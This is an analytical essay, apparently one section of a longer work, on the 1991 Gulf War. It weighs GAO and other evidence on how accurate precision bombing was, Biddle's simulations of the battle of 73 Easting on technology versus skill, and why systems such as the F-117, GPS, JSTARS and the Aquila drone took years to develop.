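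That lower figure is probably an underestimate. Of the 535 doubtful hits, 360 were doubtful because the database recorded the bomb as missing its aiming point. The misses ranged from 5 to 540 feet, but half were about 16 feet or less. In peacetime the unit treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error, but a large bomb that lands 16 feet from a radar will usually wreck it. Counting the closer half of these bombs as hits raises the rate to about 65 percent.

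The F-117s dropped bombs in 1,702 of the 2,271 strikes they were ordered to make, or 75 percent. Weather prevented 412 strikes, and mechanical faults and other problems prevented the rest. GAO multiplied this release rate by the hit rate and concluded that a planned strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target.

The Pentagon replied that hitting with two bombs out of five was still "a quantum leap in bombing accuracy". Two out of five understates the aircraft's accuracy, because the 41 percent figure includes strikes on which it dropped no bomb.

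No F-117 was lost or damaged, but this is weaker evidence for stealth than it sounds. Across all the aircraft GAO studied, somewhat under one was lost per thousand strikes. At that rate, ordinary aircraft flying the F-117's 1,299 sorties would have suffered about one loss on average, and would have had a more than one-in-three chance of suffering none. The F-117 also flew only at night, when F-111Fs, F-16s and A-10s suffered no losses either. But it attacked some of the best-defended places in Iraq, so the average rate may understate the danger it faced.

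Baghdad offers better evidence of its value. On the third day planners sent 72 F-16s to the city and its outskirts in daylight and lost two. The Air Force then stopped sending large daylight raids there. Other aircraft continued to attack the wider Baghdad area, often at night and with few or no losses, but planners left the centre to F-117s and cruise missiles.

One of the targets in that F-16 raid was the Baghdad Nuclear Research Facility. F-117s attacked it on ten days between the second and the thirty-eighth day of the war, with 84 bombs in all, and intelligence analysts still wanted four more points hit if the aim was to end all work there. The facility became a favourite Air Force example, but with much of this history left out. In the Air Force's version, 56 F-16s with unguided bombs did little damage, and a few nights later a small group of F-117s destroyed three of the four reactors.

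The evidence also did not support manufacturers' claims for the bombs. Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser guidance kit as "one target, one bomb". GAO looked at 20 targets attacked with these bombs and found that each had received at least two, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. Some of the extra bombs may have been unnecessary, because planners often ordered another attack without knowing what the last one had done.

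GAO also compared how often each type of aircraft took part in attacks that met their objective. The F-111F had about three successes for every failure, while the F-117 and the much cheaper F-16 each had about one and a half. GAO concluded that the more expensive aircraft were not generally more capable. Air & Space Forces Magazine objected that commanders had saved their scarce precision weapons for the hardest targets. The objection is serious because an aircraft sent to destroy buried bunkers will fail more often than one sent to bomb a depot. But it does not explain why the F-111F did slightly better than the F-117 when both used laser-guided bombs on the same targets.

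### Shelters, bridges and tanks

Guided bombs made the greatest difference against small, strong targets. According to Watts, a crew had to land a penetrating bomb within three or four metres of its aiming point to break open a hardened aircraft shelter. The Air Force began systematically attacking the shelters on 25 January, and Iraqi aircraft started fleeing to Iran the next day, according to a chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine. More than a hundred combat aircraft eventually flew there. The timing suggests that Iraqi commanders no longer thought the shelters were safe.

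The coalition destroyed about 290 of Iraq's 724 fixed-wing aircraft, and 313 were still intact in Iraq when the war ended. Those 313 had little effect on the fighting because the Iraqi air force had mostly stopped flying against the coalition.

Aircraft also destroyed or badly damaged about three-quarters of the bridges between central Iraq and the Kuwait front. Analysts could tell which kind of bomb had done the damage for only a small number of bridges. Destroying one of these took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, but the guided bombs cost more in total. That comparison leaves out the cost of the extra flights needed to drop unguided bombs and the risk to their crews.

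The crews hit the right bridges and helped cut the capacity of the roads to the front by about nine-tenths. But the Iraqi army did not run out of supplies, because it had already stored 300,000 tons of ammunition near the front. Coalition aircraft destroyed only about a tenth of this before the ground war. Some units ran short of food, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large study the Air Force sponsored and published in 1993, concluded that the army as a whole remained adequately supplied.

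Iraqi ground forces received many more strikes than any other kind of target. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994) describes how B-52s, A-10s and F-16s attacked them from the first day. The army made this easier by staying in place for nearly six weeks, often with its tanks in recognisable patterns. At night the sand cooled faster than the vehicles, so the vehicles stood out on infrared screens. Pilots reported good results with guided weapons, but F-16 pilots thought their unguided bombs were ineffective against tanks when dropped from high altitude.

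The CIA later estimated from aerial photographs that air attacks had destroyed 1,135 of the 2,665 tanks in twelve Iraqi divisions, or 43 percent, before the ground war. Its estimates for three heavily armoured Republican Guard divisions ranged from 13 to 30 percent. The CIA counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed, including any that had broken down or lost its crew, so the true figures may be lower.

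An Army intelligence centre examined 163 abandoned tanks on the ground and found that air attacks had done even less damage. Nearly half the tanks had no battle damage or had been blown up by the Iraqis. The others had taken 145 hits, only 28 of them from air-launched weapons. The investigators examined whichever tanks they could reach, so their sample may not be typical. Together the two studies suggest that air attacks put fewer than half of the tanks out of action, which was still a very heavy loss for an army that had not yet faced the coalition's main ground attack.

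### Targets that nobody could find

Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The coalition flew dozens of sorties a day, sometimes 90, to hunt the launchers, but has no confirmed kills. On 42 occasions F-15s went to an area from which a Scud had just been fired, and they dropped weapons on only eight of those occasions. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the coalition controlled the air, nobody jammed its sensors and the launches were easy to see at night.

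The Pentagon and the Air Power Survey nevertheless credited the hunt with reducing launches. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days, then about one a day, then three a day in the last week. The hunt may have forced crews to spend more time hiding. But GAO found no consistent relation between daily hunting sorties and launches, and the late increase shows that Iraq still had missiles and working launchers.

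Fixed targets could be just as hard to find. Planners knew of less than 15 percent of the nuclear facilities that United Nations inspectors identified after the war. The rest were not on the target list, so most of the programme survived the bombing. Iraq also later admitted to having 150,000 chemical munitions left.

Commanders also struggled to learn what their attacks had done. During the war, intelligence analysts assessed damage for only 41 percent of the strategic targets in GAO's study. Pilots flying at medium altitude often could not tell a tank from a truck, or a working tank from a wrecked one. Unsure of the results, planners sent more aircraft to the same places. Each destroyed strategic target had received, on average, about 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

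The weather was the worst in the region for 14 years. Clouds covered at least a quarter of the sky on 31 of the 43 days, and more than half on 21. On those days crews often had to rely on radar, which worked through cloud but could direct only unguided bombs. Even so, Iraq was a favorable place to use guided bombs. On average, Baghdad has cloud at or below 3,000 feet about 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at Osan in South Korea and 64 percent at St Petersburg. The war therefore did not resolve General Vogt's doubts about using lasers in Europe.

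### Large effects from small numbers

The war supports the view that a country can gain a large advantage without replacing most of its equipment. About a hundred F-117s and F-111Fs did most of the guided bombing of strategic targets, concentrating on the shelters, bunkers and control centres where accuracy mattered most. The first few dozen of these aircraft were disproportionately valuable because only a limited number of targets needed them, and older aircraft could attack large or scattered targets.

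But those hundred aircraft depended on the rest of the force. Other aircraft jammed radars and kept Iraqi fighters away, and at least 339 tankers carried out about 1,400 refuellings a day. GAO judged that it would have been difficult or impossible to achieve the same results with only a small number of guided weapons, since unguided bombs kept up the pressure on the Iraqi army for 38 days. The coalition could also return to any target it had missed, and a stronger opponent might not have given a small precision force so many chances to do so.

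Observers disagreed about what kind of change they had seen. The Pentagon's final report credited "a revolutionary new generation of high-technology weapons", along with new doctrine. Donald Rice, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the technology of air power had caught up with its theory. But Eliot Cohen, who directed the Air Power Survey, thought it "probably too soon" to declare a new era of warfare without reservation, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a defence research group.

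Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment for the Pentagon started a long debate about revolutions in military affairs. He treated the Gulf War as an early stage of such a revolution. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had raised the idea in the late 1980s, expected new ways of organising and fighting to matter more than the technology.

The war looks more like an early stage of a revolution than a finished one. In clear weather, crews could usually hit a fixed target once they knew where it was, but they were far from Perry's goal of seeing every important target at any time. According to Watts, who had led part of the Air Power Survey's work, the Air Force built its plans around guided weapons only after this war.

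## Was the victory due to technology or to training?

The American forces of 1991 were much better trained and better equipped than those of the early 1970s, so we cannot tell from the victory alone which change mattered more. Few people doubt that the coalition would have won in any case, but it is harder to explain why it lost so few soldiers. The best-supported explanation is that new weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than similar mistakes had been in earlier wars.

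### Rebuilding the forces, 1973 to 1990

The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. Volunteers usually served longer than draftees, so it was worth training them for harder jobs, but for several years the Army struggled to attract enough good recruits. In 1980 only about half of its new recruits had finished high school. Congress raised military pay sharply in 1980 and 1981, and by the late 1980s about nine in ten new recruits had finished high school. The benefit took years to spread through the ranks because sergeants are promoted from privates recruited years earlier.

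The Air Force held its first Red Flag exercise in Nevada in November 1975. Studies of earlier air wars had suggested that pilots were in most danger during their first ten or so combat missions. Red Flag let crews fly a substitute for those missions in peacetime, against simulated missile sites and American pilots using Soviet tactics. Each exercise lasted a few weeks and had room for only some squadrons, so most crews had to wait their turn. In From Balloons to Drones' *#DesertStorm30*, General Michael Loh, the Air Force's vice chief of staff in 1990, lists Red Flag with stealth, laser-guided weapons and infrared night vision as part of what he calls "the real 2nd offset strategy".

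When commanders moved most attacks to medium altitude early in the war, crews had to work out methods that Red Flag had not taught them. The foreword to Colonel Andrews's study of the air attacks on the Republican Guard describes several. In "tank plinking", F-111Fs and F-15Es attacked tanks individually with guided bombs. Crews also used cockpit videotape to judge damage. The foreword attributes these innovations to open-minded commanders and to air superiority, which made it safe to experiment.

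The Army's counterpart to Red Flag was the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, which began training visiting battalions in the early 1980s. The battalions fought a resident force that used Soviet tactics and vehicles modified to look Soviet. Lasers and sensors recorded who had hit whom, and instructors then reviewed the visitors' mistakes with them. A battalion came for only a few weeks and its soldiers soon moved to other posts, so the Army had to keep repeating the training.

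The Army also rewrote its doctrine, the official guide to how it fights. General William DePuy's 1976 manual focused on stopping the leading Soviet attackers, and many officers thought it too defensive. In 1982 the Army replaced it with AirLand Battle, which called for commanders to seize the initiative, attack the enemy's flanks and rear, and strike forces behind the front while fighting those at the front. A 1986 revision added more on planning whole campaigns. Officers needed time to learn the new doctrine after it was published. In 1983 the Army opened an advanced course for planners at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, and a small team of its graduates helped draft the ground offensive of 1991.

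The AirLand Battle doctrine explains the ground offensive, with its wide sweep around the Iraqi flank, better than it explains the air campaign. Tactical Air Command had accepted the doctrine, which treated air power mainly as support for the Army. According to *The Air Force and The Gulf War*, people in 1990 therefore expected ground forces to play the main part. Instead, a long air campaign preceded the ground offensive.

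The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 dealt with rivalry between the services by giving each regional commander clear authority over all American forces in the region and requiring officers to serve in joint posts before promotion to the highest ranks. The new authority took effect quickly, but producing a generation of officers with joint experience took longer. The law did not end the quarrels. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air forces, was "furious" when Schwarzkopf asked the Pentagon to help plan the bombing, as Schwarzkopf recalled in memoirs quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm*.

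By January 1991 these reforms were four to eighteen years old. Some observers gave them credit before the fighting began. *Five Military Lessons of the Iraq Crisis*, a policy paper published in October 1990, listed more realistic training among the decisions of the previous decade that the crisis had justified.

### Had air power already beaten the Iraqi army?

About 795,000 coalition troops took part and 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Stephen Biddle of the Institute for Defense Analyses calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. Before the war, a Washington research centre predicted 15,000 American casualties and Schwarzkopf predicted 5,000. Biddle found that even the best published forecast was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

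Many writers attribute the result to technology. Admiral Bill Owens, later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the systems acquired in the late 1970s and the 1980s "made the allied victory inevitable" (quoted in Tomes 2004, *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*). Even *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article that is sceptical about many newer weapons, credits high technology with the rapid ground victory. Carter Malkasian, a historian of recent American wars, writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the ground offensive also helped to decide the outcome but received "short shrift" in later military thinking.

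The strongest claim for technology is that the bombing had destroyed so much equipment, cut so many supply and communication lines and frightened so many soldiers that the ground forces only had to finish the job. The front-line infantry did surrender in large numbers. Baghdad announced its withdrawal from Kuwait at the end of the second day of the ground war, before the main tank battles in the west. The foreword to Andrews's study describes even the two Republican Guard divisions that stood and fought as "critically weakened by air attack".

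The political scientist Daryl Press disputed this in a 2001 article, *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, arguing that air power was not decisive and that the coalition's ground forces would have won without the long bombing campaign. According to *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post about the article, Press considered five ways bombing might have crippled the Iraqi army: by stopping its movement, breaking its communications, cutting its supplies, ruining its morale or destroying its equipment. Press concluded that none had happened to a critical degree. Bombing had damaged about 40 percent of the armoured vehicles, but the Iraqi defenders still had enough for a favourable ratio of forces when the coalition routed them.

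The blog post objects that losing two vehicles in five is serious for an army that is already outclassed, and that soldiers who seem to fight bravely may just be desperate. It also notes that the Iraqi army collapsed most completely at the front, where the bombing had been heaviest.

These accounts partly describe different Iraqi forces. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry near the border, with nine better army divisions and eight Republican Guard divisions behind them. Bombing probably did much to break the infantry, but it is hard to say how much because many conscripts may never have been willing to fight. The Saudi commander, General Khalid bin Sultan, told Time's *Military Tactics* that Iraqi soldiers were competent enough but "don't believe in what they are fighting for". The Republican Guard, which had lost less than a quarter of its tanks and could still move, resisted.

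Biddle estimates that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and that at least 600 of each fought back. In 1967 the Arab armies had 2,250 tanks and destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At the same rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles, but they destroyed only about 40. Iraq's loss of equipment to bombing therefore cannot be the main reason coalition losses were low, although bombing also helped indirectly, by changing how the surviving crews behaved.

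### The battle of 73 Easting

The battle was named after a line on the map because the desert there had almost no features. On the afternoon of 26 February, in a heavy sandstorm, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was looking for the main Republican Guard defences so that heavier units could attack them. Three of its troops, company-sized units with 68 armoured vehicles in total, ran into a brigade of the Tawakalna division spread over a 15-kilometre front. Captain H. R. McMaster, who commanded the leading troop, attacked at once. His nine M1 tanks and twelve much more lightly armoured Bradleys hit 37 Soviet-made T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

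By the end of the battle the three troops had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and beaten off several counterattacks. Iraqi fire killed one American and destroyed one Bradley, and American fire accidentally hit a second vehicle. The Iraqis suffered about 600 casualties.

Biddle gives several reasons to think the Iraqis fought. American crews heard rifle and machine-gun fire hitting their vehicles. Some Iraqi infantry hid until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. Another Iraqi battalion within earshot could have fled or surrendered while the Americans regrouped, but it stayed, and the Americans destroyed it after midnight.

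The Iraqis also made serious mistakes. They parked their tanks on the surface behind piles of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and could not stop a tank shell. American crews saw shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Iraqis had laid no systematic minefields, and their artillery could not hit moving vehicles. Their forward observation posts gave no warning of the attack, and an Iraqi lieutenant later said that the first sign of it was the turret blowing off a neighbouring tank.

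The coalition's technology made each of these mistakes worse. In the sandstorm, M1 crews could see a T-72 from more than 1,600 metres farther away than its crew could see them, because the M1's thermal sights form an image from heat. Weeks of bombing had also taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their tanks, because tanks attracted aircraft. When the first shells landed, many crews thought they were under air attack and ran for their shelters. In one sector, the Americans noticed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi position. The US Marine Corps, which fought farther east, estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty.

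American skill mattered too. The regiment had kept a tight formation through a long advance in the storm, and 85 percent of its 215 recorded shots hit their targets.

### Refighting the battle by computer

Analysts collected so much detail about the battle of 73 Easting that they could refight it in Janus, an Army combat simulation. Biddle used Janus to rerun the battle with one or two conditions changed at a time. In a simulation of the real conditions, the Americans lost two vehicles, close to their actual loss.

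| Iraqi mistakes | US thermal sights | Coalition air supremacy | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No warning | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Poor positions | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| Neither mistake | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | Yes | 16 |
| Poor positions | No | Yes | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | No | 40 |
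| Poor positions and no warning, with US units strung out | Yes | Yes | More than 25 |

Even with all their technology, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles when the Iraqis made neither mistake. A properly dug-in tank stays completely below ground until its commander sees a target, so in a sandstorm the attackers had nothing to shoot at until they came close, and their thermal sights lost most of their value. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could exploit either one alone.

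The simulations without thermal sights show how much the conditions depended on each other. When the Iraqis also received a warning, American losses rose from 16 vehicles to 39. The Americans lost almost the same number when they had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy. This is likely because air supremacy helped in these simulations mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks, and crews who received a warning were in their tanks anyway.

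The figure of almost 50 should be treated with some caution because Janus gave both sides American standards of gunnery and coordination unless analysts specified otherwise. When Biddle removed the two mistakes, he was in effect simulating an American-quality army with Iraqi equipment, which was far better than anything Iraq could have fielded. The Army ran its own version in which the dug-in tanks always left their turrets exposed, and its results were closer to Biddle's cases with one mistake. The very high losses therefore depend on both whether the defenders dig in and how well they do it.

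Evidence from outside the simulation also supports Biddle's argument. Most of the Marines' tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s model without thermal sights, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the National Training Center, units with M1A1s almost always lost to a resident force that represented an enemy with T-72s. The comparison is imperfect because the resident force knew the ground very well and the visiting units had no six-week air campaign to help them. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the better tank decides the battle.

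Skill alone does not explain the result either. The Israelis in 1967 and the British fighting the Italians in North Africa in 1941 were much better soldiers than their opponents, but their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's. Biddle concedes that nobody can measure such differences in skill precisely. But the skill gap in 1991 would have had to be enormously larger than in those wars to explain the coalition's lower loss rate by itself.

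### The critics and Biddle's replies

In 1997, *International Security*, which had published Biddle's article, printed three critical responses. Biddle (1997) answered them at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

One critic, Press, argued that either superior technology or superior skill was enough to produce a one-sided victory. At Burqan, in Kuwait, well-trained Marines with older weapons defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Press argued, Iraqi tanks fired at M1s from very close range and could not penetrate their armour.

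Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis had at least 76 T-72s but scored only four to eleven hits with them. They still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear, so poor Iraqi shooting protected the Americans at least as much as American armour did. Biddle also objected that Press had explained why the victory was one-sided, which is easier than explaining why Coalition losses were so low. Israel's victory in 1967 was also one-sided, but its loss rate was more than ten times as high.

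Press's argument is still a plausible explanation of why the coalition won. The Marine commander, General Walt Boomer, told Time that the outcome would have been the same even if the Iraqis had fought for every bunker. But Biddle better explains the coalition's low losses.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected instead that Biddle relied too heavily on one small battle and neglected air power, which had left the Iraqis blinded and pinned down. They attributed the victory to the coalition's much better picture of the battlefield. Biddle answered that Iraq had still moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. Iraqi troops had also fought almost as badly in the 1980s against Iran, which had posed no serious threat from the air. That earlier record is a good reply to the claim that bombing caused the Iraqis' lack of skill, but air power could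 still have made the consequences of poor skill much worse, as Biddle had already argued.

The third critic, Thomas Keaney, considered 73 Easting unusual because the Iraqis had seldom massed for defence on that scale. But the battle involved only about 100 of the roughly 1,200 armoured vehicles that Iraq had placed in the path of the main attacking force, the US VII Corps. Other battles against these vehicles had much the same result. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed the armour of an Iraqi brigade of about equal size in 40 minutes and suffered no casualties.

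### An isolated enemy, open desert and five months to prepare

Iraq faced the coalition almost alone. The Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, worked with the United States at the United Nations to a degree that Secretary of State James Baker called "breathtaking", according to War on the Rocks. Egypt, Syria and the Gulf monarchies joined the coalition. Because the Cold War was ending, the United States could move VII Corps out of Germany without much fear of a Soviet attack there.

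The coalition needed the five-plus months it had to prepare. The first American ground troops to arrive in August were lightly armed paratroopers, who would have struggled to stop an Iraqi armoured attack. An Air Force briefing published by Air & Space Forces Magazine shows that the coalition's fleet of fixed-wing aircraft roughly doubled between 8 November and the start of the bombing in January. The Army also used the time to adapt. In August its lessons-learned centre issued a newsletter, "Winning in the Desert", which Defense Media Network's *Gulf War Some Lessons Learned from the Land War* cites as an early record of many of the war's tactical lessons.

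Open desert suited the attackers because it let them use the full range of their guns and sights. In forests, hills or towns, M1 crews would often have seen a T-72 only when it was close enough for its crew to see them too. Biddle nevertheless expects that an equally unskilled army could suffer a similar defeat outside the desert. That may be true, but such an army would probably have more chances to hit its attackers at shorter range.

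Iraq also had fewer troops than the coalition had thought. American commanders had estimated that 547,000 Iraqi troops were in the theatre, but the Air Power Survey later put the number on the eve of the ground attack at 200,000 to 220,000. The smaller number must have made the whole campaign easier, but it explains less about the battles of 73 Easting and Medina Ridge, where the attackers had no large advantage in numbers.

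### What a technological lead could achieve alone

If precision air power had already beaten the Iraqi army, a country that fields such weapons first could expect an easy victory over almost any army without them, however well trained. Press's 2001 argument implies that good ground forces could have won without the bombing campaign, which would make the new air weapons much less important. In the 1997 exchange, Press was more optimistic about technology and expected the United States to keep winning as long as it was ahead in either weapons or skill and at least equal in the other.

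Biddle expects a technological lead to help a skilled army enormously against a poor one, but much less against an army that digs in properly, posts scouts and coordinates its weapons. A badly trained army would waste much of its lead, as the simulation with American units strung out suggests. Biddle therefore advised the Pentagon not to pay for new weapons by cutting training.

The coalition needed weapons as powerful as those it had in 1991 and the skill to use them, but Biddle doubts that the weapons even had to be better than Iraq's. He suspects the result would have been quite similar if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own.

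## Where did the twenty years go, and could they have been fewer?

The systems the United States used in Desert Storm took between three and about 22 years from serious proposal to first unit. Engineering, testing and production filled most of that time, but several programmes also lost years to budget cuts, disputes between the services and lack of interest. With steadier support, the United States could probably have had a similar force a few years earlier.

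### Six systems compared

| System | First serious proposal | Demonstration | First unit in service | State in January 1991 | Full capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bombs | 1965 | 1966–67 | 1968 | 229 US aircraft in the Gulf could guide their own | After 1991, when the Air Force began to plan around guided weapons |
| F-117 | 1974 | 1977 | 1983 | All 59 delivered, 42 in the Gulf | 1990 |
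| Tomahawk | By 1973 | 1967 (engine only) | 1984 | In service, but dependent on terrain maps | From 1993, with GPS |
| ATACMS | 1975 | 1979–82 | 1990 | First unit in the Gulf, with bomblets only | Anti-tank version cancelled in 2003 |
| GPS | 1973 | 1977–78 | 1993 | 16 of 24 satellites | 1995 |
| JSTARS | 1975 | 1982 (with a radar on the ground) | 1997 (planned) | Two test aircraft | After 1996, when the Pentagon approved full production |

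The laser-guided bomb reached its first combat crews three years after the Air Force started the programme. The F-117 took nine years, Tomahawk about 11, ATACMS 15, GPS 20 and JSTARS about 22. The median is 13 years, so "two decades" describes the whole force better than it describes most of the systems in it.

These figures are not strictly comparable. An Air Force study group had suggested laser guidance in 1958, and counting from then would make the bomb's development time ten years instead of three. The figures also treat the bomb as in service in 1968, when a few crews were trying it out, but the satellites as in service only in 1993, when the constellation was nearly complete.

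The best starting date for the whole force is the planning programme of 1973, which makes it 18 years old in January 1991. Counting from the laser-guided bomb programme of 1965 would give 26 years, but that is too early because nobody was yet trying to combine guided bombs with stealth and airborne radar. Perry's appointment in 1977, which would give 14 years, is too late because Lockheed was already building Have Blue and the Pentagon had approved GPS.

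The end date is also arbitrary, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait determined it. The last F-117 had just arrived, but GPS needed another three years and JSTARS about seven. Counted from 1973 to the planned date for JSTARS, development would have taken 24 years.

### Where the time went

The F-117's nine years are the easiest to break down. The first four to five years went mostly to studies, design work and the Have Blue tests, before the Pentagon decided to build an operational aircraft. Lockheed then took 31 months to fly the first F-117, and the Air Force took another 28 to test it and train a unit. Production lasted longer than any of these stages, and the last aircraft arrived almost seven years after the first unit became operational.

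ATACMS and JSTARS lost time between stages. The Assault Breaker tests ended in late 1982, but the Pentagon did not award the radar contract until September 1985 or approve full development of the missile until early 1986. Contractors did some useful design work in those three years, but the services spent much of the time disputing who would control the missile and which aircraft would carry the radar. Once the missile was approved, the Army got one to a unit in less than five years, while JSTARS was planned to enter service about twelve years after its contract. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Programs* (1987), a review of 49 programmes, already listed JSTARS as having problems with cost, schedule and performance.

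Budget cuts, the loss of *Challenger* and two changes in the planned number of satellites set back GPS. The first operational-series satellite reached orbit in 1989, but the Air Force needed nearly five more years to launch enough of them.

Immature electronics were the main obstacle for the tank-seeking submunitions, and better agreement between the services would not have made the sensors smaller. Delay had some benefit in other programmes because the electronics improved in the meantime. GPS receivers, for example, shrank from backpack sets to light commercial models.

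Most of the laser-guided bomb's delay came after it entered service, because the Air Force gave it a low priority until the Gulf War.

Training probably did little to delay the dates in the table, because crews could learn while factories were still delivering equipment. It mattered more for how well crews used that equipment. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), an Air Force officer's thesis, treats integrating a technology into a country's forces and strategy as one of four conditions for a lasting advantage. In one of its cases, early-warning radar, Germany started with the stronger science and the original designs, but Britain had gained the advantage by 1940.

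### When a service does not want the weapon

A successful demonstration could fail to produce a deployed system if a service opposed it. In 1978 Lockheed began work on Sea Shadow, a ship with the flat, angled surfaces of the stealth fighter. Navy leaders disliked its cost and saw it as a threat to their other ships, but Perry ordered them to help pay for a full-size version.

According to Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, Navy aircraft made 57 passes on one typical night of testing and detected Sea Shadow only twice. Rich had an obvious interest in the project, but Van Atta and colleagues also call the results excellent. The next administration then cut funding for a new destroyer. Navy leaders saw the cut as an attempt to find money for Sea Shadow, and they stopped investing in the ship.

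Van Atta and colleagues compare the F-117, Assault Breaker and the Pentagon's drones to explain why some projects moved faster. The F-117 had a narrow job that existing aircraft could not do and belonged to one service. A single contractor built it in secret, and Brown and Perry were still in office when it came up for approval. Assault Breaker needed two services and several contractors, competed with tanks and aircraft the services already wanted, and finished its tests after Brown and Perry had left.

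The comparison is plausible, but it covers only three cases and nearly all the differences favour the F-117, so it cannot show which difference mattered most. Secrecy, for example, may have helped less than having one clear owner.

### Aquila

The Army's Aquila drone shows what could happen when a program had no clear owner. It was supposed to be a small propeller-driven aircraft that four soldiers could carry, with a camera to show ground commanders what lay over the next hill. A similar DARPA drone, the Praeire I, had first flown in 1973. It weighed 75 pounds and had a modified lawnmower engine, and DARPA expected each one to cost about $10,000 in mass production.

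The Army began Aquila's main development in 1979. It planned to spend $123 million over 43 months, then $440 million on 780 aircraft, according to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), congressional testimony by the GAO official in charge of reviewing weapons purchases.

Artillery officers wanted the Aquila drone to find distant targets, intelligence officers wanted it to gather general information, and field commanders wanted it for planning operations. Van Atta and colleagues found that the Army never settled which branch should own it. General Louis Wagner, who ran Army research for part of this period, recalled unresolved disputes over basic questions, such as whether a drone should fly 30 miles or 100.

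Aquila's list of requirements grew because the program had no owner who could refuse additions. Aquila now had to identify targets by day and night, mark them with a laser for guided artillery shells, and survive Soviet air defences. To survive, it needed a jam-resistant radio link, but that link degraded the video that crews needed to find targets. In tests in 1986 and 1987, Aquila met its requirements on only 7 of 105 flights. The true number may be lower, because Rodrigues reported that contractors had unduly influenced the scoring.

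The Army abandoned Aquila in 1987. Development spending had reached more than $1 billion, about eight times the original estimate. Van Atta and colleagues write that Aquila's cost had increased "almost tenfold", which is roughly right only for development. The estimate for the whole programme rose 3.6 times, from $563 million to $2,025 million, while the number of aircraft it covered fell to 376. The estimated cost per aircraft therefore rose from about $0.7 million to $5.4 million.

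Organisation, immature technology and reduced funding all delayed the Army's drone. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) points out that several essential parts, including the jam-resistant link and the night sensor with its laser, did not exist when the Army committed to the drone in 1979. After about four years, the planned development time had grown from 43 months to 70. GAO reported in 1984 that reduced funding was also stretching the schedule. But the Army needed much of the immature technology only because it had asked a small drone to do so many jobs.

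Israel took a simpler approach. It bought several of DARPA's improved Praeire drones in 1977, developed its own models from them and used cheap drones successfully against Syrian air defences in 1982. An article in Washington Monthly put the development cost of an improved Israeli drone at $30 million.

The US Navy bought the Pioneer, a later drone in this Israeli line, in December 1985 and put it aboard a battleship a year later. Because the Navy had skipped the usual development stage, it found the faults in service. Ship electronics interfered with the drones, many crashed, and the Navy spent another $50 million on repairs and improvements. Pioneer never met all its requirements, but it flew nearly 300 reconnaissance sorties in Desert Storm, while Aquila flew none.

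### How the fastest projects saved time

The GBU-28, a bomb for destroying deep bunkers, went from request to combat in 33 days. When the air campaign began, 2,000-pound bombs could not break into some Iraqi command bunkers. On 25 January 1991, Lockheed called the Army's Watervliet Arsenal in New York (Snyder, 2011, *Twenty-three days...a point in time*). Machinists there worked around the clock to turn stockpiled howitzer barrels into bomb casings and delivered the first two on 17 February. On 27 February, the day before the ceasefire, American aircrew used the bomb against a bunker at Taji, near Baghdad.

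Other accounts give shorter times because they start or end their counts at different points. Snyder counts 23 days, ending with delivery from the arsenal. Air Power Australia counts two weeks from approval of the design on 13 February. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, gives 28 days.

The engineers could work this fast because they already had most of the parts. According to FAS's *Guided Bomb Unit-28 (GBU-28)*, they made the casings from gun barrels, chosen for their strength and weight, and added the laser guidance kit from an existing bomb, the GBU-27. Laboratory staff poured in the explosive by hand. The F-111F and its crews were already using laser-guided bombs, so the Air Force did not need a new aircraft or long training.

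The Air Force also postponed much of the work that makes a weapon dependable. Engineers tested the guidance and fins in flight, and on 26 February they fired a bomb along a track into more than 20 feet of concrete. The next day crews dropped the only two that the Air Force used in the war, and at least one hit its exact aiming point. After the war the Air Force modified the design and tested it further. The GBU-28 therefore shows how quickly engineers can solve an urgent problem with parts in stock, but not how quickly they can build a stockpile.

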